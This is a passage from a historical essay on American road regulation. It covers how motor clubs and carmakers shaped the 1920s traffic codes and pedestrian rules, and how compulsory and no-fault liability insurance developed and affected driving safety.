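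Such retaliation gave states a reason to reach agreements. By 1930, according to the conference's notes, states generally let visitors drive their own cars for fifteen days to six months, but many did so only if the visitor's home state did the same. A state that refused visitors therefore risked having its own residents refused elsewhere.

A federal licence was another possible solution. In 1911 Representative Wanger of Pennsylvania introduced a bill for one that would have exempted travellers from the licence rules of the states they crossed. Thirty-five large cities backed a federally enforced licence at a road builders' convention in 1936. But licensing stayed with the states, and their officials worked out common standards among themselves. Seven eastern states formed a conference of motor vehicle administrators in 1921, and by 1924 a group of north-eastern states had adopted uniform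 examinations and uniform grounds for revoking a licence.

The 1930 model law treated a licence from any state as equal to the host state's own, provided the driver was over sixteen. Visitors from states without licences could drive for thirty days a year in a car registered at home. The conference admitted that this would let some people drive who couldn't have passed the host state's test, but thought the convenience was worth the risk, which would shrink as more states adopted licensing.

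Mutual recognition created a loophole for bad drivers, who could lose a licence in one state and get another in a neighbouring state. The model law forbade anyone to drive on another state's licence while suspended, or within a year of having a licence revoked. Officials could enforce this only if they knew about the suspension. In 1958 Congress passed the Beamer Resolution, which let states make traffic safety agreements with one another. Under the Driver License Compact that followed, states exchange information about offenders, and each driver is supposed to hold only one licence, issued by the home state.

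By 1996, 45 states and the District of Columbia belonged to the compact, according to *Driver License Administration Requirements and Fees* (Teets, 1996). A national index of drivers who had lost or been refused a licence held about 24 million records. States sent it roughly 127,000 inquiries about applicants a day, and about 3% produced a match. Joining the index was voluntary, but every state took part. Recognition of out-of-state licences was almost complete by then, though New York still required visiting drivers to be over 17.

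## Car interests help write the national traffic code, 1923 to 1930

The model licence law of 1930 was part of a national traffic code that motor clubs and carmakers helped to pay for and draft. The rising death toll gave them a reason to get involved. The historian Peter Norton estimates in *Street Rivals* (2007) that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. Norton says in *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible radio documentary, that motor vehicles were killing 17,000 or 18,000 people a year by 1923, three-quarters of them pedestrians. About half of the pedestrians who died in cities were under 16. Many people concluded that cars had to slow down.

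### Cincinnati votes on speed governors

In 1917 Cincinnati limited cars to 8 miles an hour in the business district and 15 in residential districts. The same law confined pedestrians to pavements and crossings for the first time. Motorists generally ignored the speed limits. In June 1922 a committee led by a lawyer, Eli Frankenstein, announced a petition for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to carry a governor set to 25 miles an hour. A governor is a device that stops the engine from driving the car above a set speed. Because it limited the car itself, the rule would have been harder to ignore than an ordinary speed limit and a much bigger threat to anyone selling cars.

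The committee included two railwaymen, a postman and the president of a rubber company, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. All of the committee's $1,392.66 came from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915.

Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 people and companies and bought full-page newspaper advertisements. They warned that the ordinance "builds a wall around the city", because visitors' cars would need governors too. They pointed out that a driver could still shift into neutral and coast downhill at any speed. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council opposed the measure.

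In November 1923 the measure lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, or about 87% to 13%. Norton reports that 42,000 people had signed petitions for it, three times the number who voted for it. Some signers may not have been able to vote, but the campaign probably changed many minds.

Norton attributes the campaign to frightened local car businesses, and argues that they learned from it, more than from anything else, that they had to fight for the car's place in the city. The list of donors suggests that opposition extended beyond the car trade. It included doctors and trade unionists, and the average gift was about $3.35, though a few large companies may have given much of the total. But in a survey of police chiefs published in 1926, 318 wanted their cities to require governors and 161 did not. The speeds they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

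### How "jaywalker" changed its meaning

Carmakers, dealers, motor clubs and allied businesses called themselves "motordom". Norton argues that they could not defend fast cars as long as most people thought of the street as a public space, open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct others. On that view, a motorist who drove faster than a horse and hit somebody was to blame. Judges and juries usually agreed. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". Motordom therefore had to change people's idea of what a street was for before it could change the law much.

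In 1920 Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned that bad publicity over traffic deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. His solution was to persuade city people that streets were made for vehicles and that pedestrians should take more responsibility for their own safety.

Ridicule worked better than arrests. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jay walker" was at first someone who didn't know how to walk in a city and, for instance, blocked other people on the pavement. Drivers were using the word against pedestrians by 1909, when Chicago chauffeurs complained that their joyriding would harm nobody if there were less jaywalking. By the early 1920s safety campaigners used it for anyone who crossed the street away from a corner.

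Norton describes how they spread this meaning. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled people into mock outdoor courts and lectured them in front of a crowd. New York distributed 600,000 warning cards in 1923, and at a parade there a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Some people resisted. A Michigan couple crossed wherever they liked and collected about 15 warning cards from Boy Scouts. Others tried to popularise "jay driver", but the term never caught on. By 1930 "jaywalker" was an ordinary word, and most people accepted, willingly or not, that streets were mainly for cars.

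Norton's evidence connects the word "jaywalker" more firmly with motor clubs and taxi companies than with carmakers. Hayes's club used the word in its publicity. John Hertz, president of Chicago's Yellow Cab Company, said in 1922 that the company feared the jaywalker "worse than the anarchist". Safety councils, police departments and Boy Scouts did much of the work on the street, usually with the backing of local car businesses.

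### Los Angeles drafts an ordinance

A Los Angeles traffic ordinance that took effect in January 1925 made pedestrians in busy districts use crosswalks and obey signals. The Los Angeles Traffic Commission had brought in Miller McClintock, a young researcher who had studied street traffic at Harvard, to draft it. The commission was a private business group, and its president, Paul Hoffman, sold Studebaker cars.

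Studebaker then paid for a traffic research bureau at Harvard, named it after the company's president, Albert Erskine, and had McClintock run it. A Studebaker dealer had already led the group that commissioned McClintock's draft of the Los Angeles ordinance. The grant came after the ordinance, so it can't explain what he wrote there, but it made a leading traffic expert dependent on a carmaker just as other cities were looking for rules to copy.

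Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a digest of articles by and about the historian, claims that the ordinance became the template for the whole country. It could do so because a national body was already looking for common rules.

### Who paid for Hoover's conferences

Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce and later president, opened the first National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in Washington on 15 December 1924. More than 900 people came, according to Transportation History's *A First-of-a-Kind Highway Safety Conference Takes Place in Washington, D.C* (2021). Hoover told them that about 65% of the people using streets and roads at any moment were pedestrians, and that streets belonged to "all the people and to no one special class".

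Nine national associations worked with Hoover's department to organise and finance the meeting. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924) names the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented carmakers; the American Automobile Association (AAA), which represented motorists' clubs; and the taxi owners' association. The other six were two railway associations, two insurers' associations, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Safety Council. Car interests were a third of the sponsors. The street railways competed with cars for passengers and road space, and insurers paid for crashes, so the sponsors did not all want the same thing.

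Eight committees had worked for six months before the delegates arrived. The director of the Census chaired the one on statistics, North Carolina's highway chief chaired the one on construction, and a professor chaired the one on insurance. Three chairmen came from the car world:

- Roy Britton, president of the Automobile Club of Missouri, chaired the committee on traffic control, which proposed the rules for pedestrians.
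- H. M. Crane, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, chaired the committee on the motor vehicle.
- George Graham, a vice-president of the Chandler Motor Car Company, chaired the committee on public relations.

Hoover told the second conference, in March 1926, that the delegates had enlarged Graham's publicity committee and made it a steering committee with the job of creating new committees (National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, 1926). A carmaker's executive therefore led the group that set the agenda between meetings.

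One of the new committees drafted the Uniform Vehicle Code, the model state traffic law. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926) lists the committee's 34 members and gives affiliations for nearly all of them. The table sorts them by interest and compares them with the 11-member executive committee that ran the conference in 1930, as listed in the conference's *Ways and Means to Traffic Safety* (1930).

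| Interest | Drafting committee, 1926 | Executive committee, 1930 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public officials, including police | 10 | 0 |
| Lawyers working on uniform state laws | 5 | 0 |
| Motor clubs | 3 | 1 |
| Car and truck makers | 1 | 1 |
| Makers of parts and tyres | 0 | 2 |
| Taxi companies | 1 | 1 |
| Railways and street railways | 2 | 2 |
| Insurers | 2 | 2 |
| Safety councils | 2 | 1 |
| Editors and publishers | 3 | 0 |
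| US Chamber of Commerce | 0 | 1 |
| Others | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 11 |

Motor clubs, vehicle makers and taxi companies had only five of the 34 seats on the drafting committee, and the one vehicle maker built trucks. Officials had ten seats. Neither committee had a seat specifically for car dealers.

Seats are only a rough measure of influence, partly because people moved between groups. M. O. Eldridge represented the AAA at the 1924 conference but joined the drafting committee as Washington's director of traffic. David Beecroft, listed in the table as a publisher, worked for a firm that produced motor-trade magazines, and by 1930 he was with Bendix, a maker of car parts. Drafting the text also gave more influence than voting on it. The committee's draftsman, J. Allen Davis, was a lawyer for the Automobile Club of Southern California, and its secretary came from the AAA. The National Conference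 on Street and Highway Safety later thanked the California club for "substantial contributions to the staff work" on the code between 1925 and 1930.

The executive committee of 1930 supervised the conference's activities instead of drafting laws. Its members all came from the 11 associations that by then paid for the conference, and none was a public official. McClintock held the safety council's seat. The Secretary of Commerce still chaired the conference, but other officials could influence it only through its other committees or on the floor.

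### What the conferences recommended

The 1924 conference recommended that states license all drivers, create special traffic courts and collect accident reports. It also recommended green lights for "proceed" and red for "stop". It called for "a minimum of restrictive laws", and it wanted states to pass the main traffic laws and cities to handle only local matters such as parking. This was a call for pre-emption, in which a higher government's rules displace those of a lower one. Pre-emption suited drivers who travelled between cities. It also suited car businesses, because the lowest speed limits and the Cincinnati petition had come from cities.

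The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety recommended that states bar cities from setting speed limits below 15 miles an hour and require drivers everywhere to keep to a "reasonable and proper" speed. It also recommended requiring pedestrians in cities to use marked crossings and to cross with the traffic when streets were congested. Motorists would have to let pedestrians use the crossings safely. The conference listed requirements for vehicles, including brakes that could stop a car within 50 feet from 20 miles an hour, but it did not propose speed governors.

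The drafting committee turned many of these principles into three model acts, which it finished in January 1926:

1. The registration act required owners to register their vehicles every year, display number plates and hold a certificate of title, which made stolen cars harder to sell.
2. The licence act set a minimum age of 16, or 18 for chauffeurs, and let a state department suspend a licence for any reason it thought sufficient, subject to appeal. It made the parent, guardian or employer who signed a young driver's application jointly liable for damage the driver caused by negligence.
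3. The act on driving contained the rules of the road, from overtaking and turning to speed, signs and equipment. Drivers had to stop after an accident, identify themselves and help the injured. Garages had to report damaged cars within 24 hours.

The third act set speeds of 15 miles an hour in congested districts, 20 in residential districts and 35 in open country. Driving faster was unlawful "prima facie", meaning that a court would presume the speed was unreasonable unless the driver showed otherwise. A driver doing 30 on an empty residential street at dawn might therefore escape a fine, and a driver doing 15 through a dense crowd might still get one. This rule was more flexible than a fixed limit and also more generous than earlier limits. Cincinnati had allowed 8 miles an hour downtown in 1917, and Norton found that the median state limit for cities in 1906 was 10.

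Hoover told the second conference that the code was perhaps its "outstanding concrete accomplishment". He also cited a study in which states with modern motor laws had an accident hazard 25% to 30% lower than other states, but acknowledged that a law's effect was hard to isolate when so many other things differed. The conference's enforcement programme included traffic courts, permanent records of convictions, and a ban on paying police or judges out of the fines they collected.

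The code had no legal force until a state legislature adopted it. The drafting committee recommended sending it to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body that prepares model laws for the states, and expected each state's lawyers to study it before a vote. By May 1930, about 23 states had adopted at least one of the acts or changed their laws to resemble them. Most had taken up the rules of the road, but fewer had done so with licensing. Robert Lamont, by then Secretary of Commerce, told the third conference that month that progress was "far from adequate". Traffic deaths had risen from 22,000 in 1925 to 31,000 in 1929.

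### From Los Angeles to a model city ordinance

A state code left out many matters that cities had to settle, such as parking and police control of junctions. In 1927 and 1928 another committee wrote the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance to cover these. William Metzger of Detroit, a director of the AAA, chaired the committee. He had been one of the city's first car dealers and had helped found a car company. The Automobile Club of Southern California contributed staff work to this document too.

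Papers Past's *City Traffic*, a 1929 newspaper report, described the national code's eight main proposals as closely parallel to an ordinance already in force in one city. That similarity and the help from a Los Angeles motor club both fit the claim that Los Angeles provided the template. Many people other than motorists accepted the code. Wilmette Life (1928), a suburban Chicago newspaper, listed insurers, the National Safety Council, street railways and steam railways among its supporters, alongside carmakers, motor clubs and taxi owners.

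By 1930 scores of cities and towns had adopted the ordinance, and New Jersey and Wisconsin had applied most of it to all their municipalities. The revised code had four acts, because theft had become a separate one, and included several sections on pedestrians. These gave pedestrians priority at intersections, and the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety wanted education and enforcement to stop them from crossing anywhere else. The conference defended this with accident records, in which most of the pedestrians hit were crossing between intersections or at intersections without signals.

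### Objections to Norton's account

Some city governments restricted pedestrians well before car interests organised. Kansas City adopted an ordinance against jaywalking in 1912, and Cincinnati passed one in 1917, six years before its vote on speed governors, as Cincinnati Magazine's *Cincinnati Surrendered To The Automobile When Jaywalking Was Outlawed* recounts. Eno's 1909 folder had already advised New Yorkers to cross at right angles.

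Norton answers that such rules achieved little until customs changed. When Kansas City's police tried to clear pedestrians from the roadway, some women hit them with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down Joliet's requirement that people cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Cincinnati did not mark its compulsory crosswalks, and when the Cincinnati Post sent a 12-year-old reporter to jaywalk in five places, he got one polite reprimand. This evidence supports Norton's view of how people behaved on the street. It also means that car interests did not invent the rule, though they made it respectable and helped spread it across the country.

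A second objection is that many campaigners simply wanted fewer people to die. Schools and safety councils did not sell cars, and their work with children seemed to succeed. Lamont told the 1930 conference that deaths among adults had more than doubled in seven years while those among children had risen by less than a quarter, and he credited safety lessons and school patrols for the difference. Norton accepts that reformers took part, and describes some as pragmatic. But a rule can save lives and still move the burden of avoiding crashes from drivers to pedestrians. Children may have been safer partly because they had stopped playing in the street, which is the change Norton describes.

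The last objection is that the rules would probably have moved in motorists' favour without any campaign, because there were so many of them. Lamont's death rates imply about 9 million registered cars in 1920 and 26 million in 1929. The historian Scott Bottles, whom Norton quotes, argued in a study of Los Angeles that "the public decided" to make driving easier. The Cincinnati vote also supports the objection, although voters there were judging one awkward device rather than the rights of pedestrians.

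*When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, an extract from Norton's later book, denies that the change was "the choice of a democratic majority" or the product of a free market. City motorists were still a minority in the 1920s, and motordom had money and a national organisation. Hoover's estimates complicate both positions. In the speech in which he put pedestrians at 65% of street users, he also guessed that 75% of Americans made some use of cars. Many people were therefore both pedestrians and car users, and might have wanted both fast roads and safe crossings. The growth in car ownership can explain why the rules eventually favoured drivers, but it explains less well why they did so as early as 1925, or why motor clubs supplied the people who drafted them.

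### Which rules car interests shaped

Car interests had the most influence on the rules about speed and where people could cross the street. A motor club president chaired the committee that proposed the pedestrian rules in 1924, a motor club's lawyer drafted the code, and a former dealer chaired the committee on the city ordinance. Carmakers mainly contributed money, publicity and Graham's leadership of the steering committee. Car interests had less influence on road signs, which highway officials had already largely designed. Almost everyone at the conferences supported licensing, including the police and the motor clubs.

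Carmakers also took on few new duties. The code required brakes, horns, mirrors and lamps, but the first conference only "urged" manufacturers to put the accelerator far enough from the brake that drivers wouldn't confuse them. The conference treated crashes mainly as the fault of careless people. In the 1960s, Ralph Nader attacked industry-funded safety bodies for the same emphasis.

Pedestrians had sympathisers at the conferences but no organisation of their own. The 1924 delegates included representatives of women's clubs, parents' and teachers' associations, churches and trade unions, and Eno also attended. Two women sat on the 1926 drafting committee, listed by home town with no affiliation. Norton records that newspaper readers in St. Louis had called for "the common people and the pedestrian to organize". No pedestrians' league helped pay for the conferences, and by 1930 only associations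 that paid had seats on the executive committee.

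## Liability insurance for drivers since 1898

The model traffic code required drivers to stop after a crash and identify themselves, but a name was of little use to the victim if the driver had no money. Economists call people judgment-proof if they can't pay in full the damages a court would award. Their victims aren't fully compensated, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how being judgment-proof also gives people less reason to avoid hurting anyone.

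### A driver with $500 and a $5,000 injury

Suppose a driver who has $500 in assets causes an injury that costs a pedestrian $5,000. The pedestrian sues and wins the full amount, but collects only $500 and bears the other $4,500.

The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter the driver. Suppose a careless driver has a 2% chance of causing such an injury in a year and a careful driver has a 1% chance. Driving carefully takes extra time that the driver values at $20 a year. Care is worth that much because it prevents $50 of expected harm, which is 1% of $5,000. But the driver can lose at most $500, so care saves the driver only 1% of $500, or $5. Since that is less than $20, a driver who thinks only about money will be careless.

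If the law requires $5,000 of cover, the victim recovers everything. The effect on driving depends on what the insurer can observe. The table assumes that premiums equal the expected payout and ignores the insurer's running costs.

| Driver's position | Victim recovers | Yearly cost if careless | Yearly cost if careful | Saved by taking care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance | $500 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
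| Full cover, priced by how carefully the driver drives | $5,000 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Full cover at one price for everyone | $5,000 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

When the insurer can observe care, the driver drives carefully, because spending $20 worth of time saves $50. When it can't, the driver has even less reason to be careful than before. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached the same result with a general model, where compulsory cover tends to increase care if insurers can observe it and reduce care if they can't.

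A premium also affects who drives. An uninsured driver who values a year's driving at $40 will still drive carelessly, because the driver's expected cost is $10, although the expected harm is $100. A premium of $50 or more would keep that driver off the road. But it would also stop someone who valued driving at $200 and had only $30 to spend on insurance. For this reason, among others, Shavell found that the best requirement may be less than full cover. A state could instead require drivers to own a minimum amount of money or property, which wouldn't make drivers less careful but would exclude poorer people.

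The example leaves out the driver's fear of being hurt. That fear makes even an insured driver more careful, although it does less to protect pedestrians, because hitting one seldom injures the driver.

### Early policies often left victims unpaid

American motorists could buy liability insurance by 1898. PropertyCasualty360's *A condensed history of personal auto insurance* (2023) notes that two of the first known policyholders, Gilbert Loomis and Dr Truman Martin, bought it by choice. They wanted to protect their own money, and the early contracts often did little for people injured by the policyholder.

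Pike told fellow insurance specialists in *Some Aspects of the Compulsory Automobile Insurance Movement* (1922) that, until shortly before then, most policies promised only to reimburse owners for damages they had paid. A bankrupt owner paid nothing, so the insurer owed nothing. Pike also repeated allegations that some insurers' agents had bought policies back from owners after an accident. A victim could try to seize the car, but it lost most of its value within about three years and often had a loan secured on it. Some owners registered fictitious loans to deter creditors.

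States first required insurance for vehicles that carried paying passengers. New Jersey began in 1916, and nine other states had such laws by 1922, though some applied only in large cities. New York's 1922 law required taxis and buses in its largest cities to carry $2,500 of insurance for each judgment, and the insurer had to pay even if the owner was bankrupt. Few private cars were insured. *Compulsory Insurance*, a New Zealand newspaper report from 1926, put the insured share at about a quarter of the 20 million motor vehicles in the United States.

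### What Hoover's insurance committee wanted

The insurance committee of Hoover's first National Conference on Street and Highway Safety reported in November 1924. Seven of its 20 members worked for insurers or their associations, and William Metzger represented the carmakers' chamber. The committee left compensation for victims out of its *Report of the Committee on Insurance* (1924) because, it said, the conference was about preventing accidents. It asked insurers to keep uniform accident records, help write a standard manual for drivers and inspect the brakes, steering and lights of the cars they insured.

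The committee also collected 1,897 accident reports from insurers' files, covering 244 cities. Cars had hit pedestrians in 46% of these accidents. The insurers blamed a careless driver in 33% of cases, a careless pedestrian in 29% and both parties in 19%. The committee acknowledged that many answers rested on judgment. Insurers who had to defend drivers in court also had a reason to blame pedestrians.

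The committee considered charging careful drivers less, which would have moved them from the third row of the table above toward the second. It rejected the idea for individual motorists because insurers couldn't tell who was careful. The average private car produced one injury claim in twenty years, so 95% of drivers had no claim in a given year. A driver twice as dangerous as average would still have no claim in about 90% of years.

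The savings would also have been tiny. The average premium was about $30. To give a 10% discount to the 95% of drivers without a claim, insurers would have had to raise the basic price to $33.15, so a driver with a clean record would have paid $29.83, saving 17 cents. If insurers had charged the whole cost of the discount to the other 5%, those drivers would have paid $87 each. The committee expected drivers facing such penalties to go without insurance. One member, William Brosmith of the Travelers Insurance Company, disagreed that individual rating was impracticable.

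The committee, many of whose members were insurance men, preferred to deter bad driving with penalties that no insurance policy could cover. It wanted states to suspend the licence of any driver who injured someone through carelessness or by breaking the law, and to impound the car. It argued that these penalties would work because drivers and owners couldn't escape them by a contract made before the accident.

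### Connecticut and Massachusetts choose different laws

Connecticut's 1925 law let most motorists drive without insurance until they were involved in a crash that injured someone or caused damage above a set amount. PropertyCasualty360 gives that amount as $100, though an insurance company president put it at $50 in 1928. After such a crash, the state could require drivers to show that they could cover at least $10,000 for death or injury and $1,000 for property damage in future, by insurance or otherwise. Drivers who failed to do so could lose their licences. Maine, Minnesota, Rhode Island and Vermont passed similar laws in 1927. These laws could leave a driver's first victim unpaid, because drivers did not have to show that they could pay until after their first crash.

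Massachusetts spent six years deciding on a stricter law. In 1920 two state officials recommended compulsory insurance, but a second inquiry concluded that compulsory insurance might increase injuries and proposed giving victims a claim on the car instead. A legislative committee revived the idea of compulsory insurance in January 1925, and the law took effect on 1 January 1927. Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts* describes how it worked.

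The registration office issued number plates only to owners who brought an insurer's certificate, so an owner who could not find an insurer could not register a car. The policy had to cover $5,000 for one person's injuries and $10,000 for one accident, but not damage to property. The insurer had to pay the victim even if the policyholder had broken the terms, and could try to recover the money from the policyholder afterward.

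Britain followed with the Road Traffic Act 1930, which required drivers to have insurance for injuries to other people. Victims' compensation then depended on insurers staying solvent. The government appointed a committee in 1936 after five insurers had failed, according to Commercial Motor's *Call for Central* (1937). In 1946 British insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people injured by uninsured drivers.

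Most American states took much longer to make insurance compulsory. New York did so in 1956 and North Carolina in 1957, but the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Protection Against the Financially Irresponsible Motorist* (1961) still described laws that applied only after an accident as the more widely accepted kind. Most other states made insurance compulsory only after 1970. Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003) counts 22 states with compulsory insurance by 1975 and 45 by 1997.

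### Why insurers and motorists opposed compulsion

Many insurers fought compulsory insurance, even though it seemed likely to benefit them. Edson Lott, the president of the United States Casualty Company, gave their reasons in *Financial Responsibility of Automobile Drivers* in 1928. Lott was most worried that insurers would lose the power to refuse bad risks. If nobody could drive without cover, the state would have to stop insurers from turning people away at will, and Massachusetts had given car owners the right to appeal when an insurer cancelled their policy.

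Lott's example was a butcher's delivery truck that had six accidents in about nine months. The insurer cancelled the policy, and the butcher appealed, arguing that the shop had promptly dismissed the drivers involved. The appeal board ordered the insurer to continue the coverage. Lott considered the law a "positive menace" to safety because it let a business that repeatedly hired reckless drivers stay on the road.

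Lott also thought compulsory insurance burdened people who did little harm. In Nebraska, farmers reportedly owned 40% of the vehicles and were involved in about 1% of the accidents, and nearly all could pay for damage. Lott preferred taking away the licence and registration of anyone who failed to pay a court judgment. That would have given drivers a strong reason to pay, but a driver without the money still couldn't have paid. Another fear was that compulsory insurance would fail and lead to state-run insurance.

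Insurers had another reason to object, because the Massachusetts insurance commissioner set their prices each year after public hearings. One commissioner, Wesley Monk, resigned when the governor demanded rates that Monk thought too low. Blanchard calculated that claims from 1927 to 1935 came to $137.5 million, 13% more than the rates had allowed for. Shareholder-owned companies lost money on this insurance, but some policyholder-owned companies had lower expenses and could pay dividends, so the losses were partly due to how the shareholder-owned companies were run.

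Motorists' groups argued that insured drivers would become reckless, as did the carmakers' National Automobile Chamber of Commerce. *Compulsory Insurance*, a 1927 newspaper report, lists the carmakers' objections, including the lack of evidence on how much victims had lost. The American Automobile Association also objected that careful motorists would have to pay because others had no money. The US Chamber of Commerce saw no reason to think compulsion would reduce accidents, according to *The National Chamber of Commerce*. Massachusetts made insurance compulsory against the wishes of many insurers and car interests.

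Figures from Massachusetts seemed to give the warnings about recklessness some support. From 1927 to 1933, injury claims per insured car rose by 39% there, compared with 9% in ten other states. *A Compulsory Law*, a New York correspondent's report from 1928, had already blamed drivers who felt assured of compensation. But the average claim fell by 14% in Massachusetts and rose by 10% in the other states, so the total cost of claims per insured car rose by about 20% in both places. The increase in Massachusetts claims seems to have come more from people making small claims because they now knew that every car was insured than from dangerous driving. Blanchard thought the law had probably increased claims, but could not tell how much fraud had contributed.

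### How insurers can change the way people drive

An insurer can charge more for dangerous driving, refuse to cover it or attach conditions to the policy. It can also inspect cars, train drivers and study crashes. Motor insurers have tried all of these, and most worked better on businesses than on private motorists.

Premiums varied mainly by place. In 1932, insuring one class of car cost $90 in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and $19 in Pittsfield. The 1924 committee had hoped that such differences would make cities work harder to prevent accidents. But a Chelsea driver could not lower the premium by driving better, because it depended almost entirely on the neighbours' crashes. Massachusetts still ignored drivers' records in 1954, when The Harvard Crimson reported that rates based on them would begin two years later. Some insurers now measure driving more directly, using devices that record speed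 and braking.

Insurers could judge companies with at least ten vehicles more easily because these companies had enough accidents for chance to average out. They charged each company according to its own accident record and did much more to change its habits. They supplied application forms for hiring drivers, pointed out drivers with bad accident records and ran classes on safe driving and local traffic rules. They also sent inspectors to check vehicles, though they attributed only 50 of about 1,825 injury accidents to defective equipment. The committee suspected that bad brakes had contributed to others.

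Where the law requires insurance, insurers can keep a dangerous driver off the road if they all refuse to cover him. Legislatures have been reluctant to give insurers that much power. Massachusetts let drivers appeal, and many states created schemes that divide the drivers no company wants among the insurers. These drivers can therefore often stay on the road by paying more for insurance.

Policy conditions present a similar difficulty. Ordinary American policies did not cover drivers who were racing or under 14, and some also excluded drunk drivers. Such a clause gives policyholders a reason to obey, but if they break it, the victim may get nothing. Massachusetts protected victims by making the insurer pay first and then recover the money from the policyholder. Insurers could recover little from policyholders without savings, so the clause deterred them much less.

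Insurers gained influence over car design through research. American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and in 1995 it began publishing ratings from its own crash tests. Buyers could then compare models, which gave carmakers a commercial reason to build stronger cars without any change in the law.

### Whether compulsory insurance made roads more dangerous

Moral hazard might be small in practice, since even a fully insured driver wants to avoid being hurt. Cohen and Dehejia tested this with data on American states from 1970 to 1998, a period when most states made insurance compulsory. They left out states and years with no-fault insurance to separate the effect of compulsory insurance from that of other reforms. Compulsory insurance laws reduced the uninsured share of motorists by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%.

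The effect on deaths was harder to measure. Comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers could mislead, because dangerous roads might lead people to buy insurance. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used only the changes in insurance that followed new laws requiring it. They estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased road deaths by about 2%.

On those figures, a typical compulsory insurance law should have increased deaths by almost 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia directly compared deaths with and without such laws, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in most versions of the comparison. They suggest that newly insured drivers took less care while those who remained illegally uninsured took more, partly offsetting the extra deaths. That is plausible, but it weakens the 2% estimate, because the method assumes that a law affects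 deaths only by getting more people insured. Cohen and Dehejia argue that this makes their estimate too low. The estimate was also not statistically significant when they used only the four years around each law, about a third of the data.

Other evidence is mixed. An earlier study by Derrig and colleagues found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on death rates. States that raised their minimum cover between 1982 and 2006 tended to have more deaths afterward, which fits moral hazard. But *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) found that insurance cover and claims increased when states began to license undocumented migrants, with no detectable change in deaths. Those states changed who could drive legally as well as who had insurance, so the study cannot isolate the effect of insurance. Taken together, the evidence makes some moral hazard likely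 but does not show how many deaths compulsory insurance has caused.

British figures would not show how compulsory insurance affected road deaths either, because the Road Traffic Act 1930, which introduced it, also abolished the speed limit for ordinary cars. Compulsory insurance also has benefits that a count of deaths leaves out, above all the money paid to injured people.

### No-fault insurance

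Even when a driver was insured, the victim usually had to prove in court that the driver was at fault. No-fault schemes avoid much of this by having injured people claim from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash. In return, the law limits their right to sue. Saskatchewan in Canada adopted such a scheme in 1946, and Massachusetts became the first American state to do so in 1971.

Cost was a major reason for the change to no-fault insurance in Massachusetts. During the debate, Time reported that the state's required liability cover cost $128.37 a year, compared with a national average of $89. The bill cut premiums for injury cover by 15%, and insurers expected to recoup the lost income through lower legal and administrative costs. Sixteen states had no-fault systems by 1975, though some later abandoned them.

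Cohen and Dehejia estimated that limiting lawsuits increased road deaths by about 6%, and they kept that figure in the version published in 2004. They compared no-fault states with states that required insurance but did not limit lawsuits. Some earlier researchers had found more deaths, while others had found no effect or fewer deaths. Many of them had not separated the effect of limiting lawsuits from that of the compulsory insurance that usually came with it. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate improves on that work, but it became statistically insignificant when they used only the years around each reform.

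### Can insurers replace safety regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that private insurers could sometimes regulate safety better than governments. A regulator has to know what precautions are reasonable, who is taking them and how large the penalty should be. Insurers collect such information every day because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue wrote that government officials are not paid for performance. Where insurers do this work well, the law could stick to simple rules about who is liable and leave much of the detail to them.

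The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this hope was misleading. They accepted that insurers take steps against moral hazard, the extra carelessness that insurance creates, but denied that insurance often replaces safety regulation or adds much to it. An insurer can reduce that carelessness without making people any safer than they would have been uninsured.

Motor insurance gives each side some support. The training and inspection that insurers gave to company fleets closely resembled regulation, and they covered details that no traffic code mentioned. For private motorists, insurers set prices by town for decades and relied on the police and courts to punish bad driving. They could also make money without making anyone safer, because a company that prices a danger correctly can collect higher premiums for it.

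Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, takes a middle position in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and argues that the effect depends on the market. Trout lists judgment-proof customers as one of the conditions that matter. Drivers with little to lose had weak reasons to be careful before they bought insurance, so a well-informed insurer could improve their behaviour.

An insurer has less reason to pay for safety when its policy covers only part of the loss. If the policy pays at most $5,000 and a crash causes a $50,000 injury, the insurer bears only a tenth of the loss. It will pay for a safety measure only if its own savings justify the cost, even when the victim would gain far more.

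## Vehicle safety law, driverless cars and the powers of cities, 1966 to 2026

Police, courts and insurers concentrated on drivers, and for decades American carmakers decided almost alone how well a car would protect the people inside it. State codes required basic equipment such as brakes, but generally did not set a minimum strength for doors or limit how badly the steering column could injure the driver's chest in a crash.

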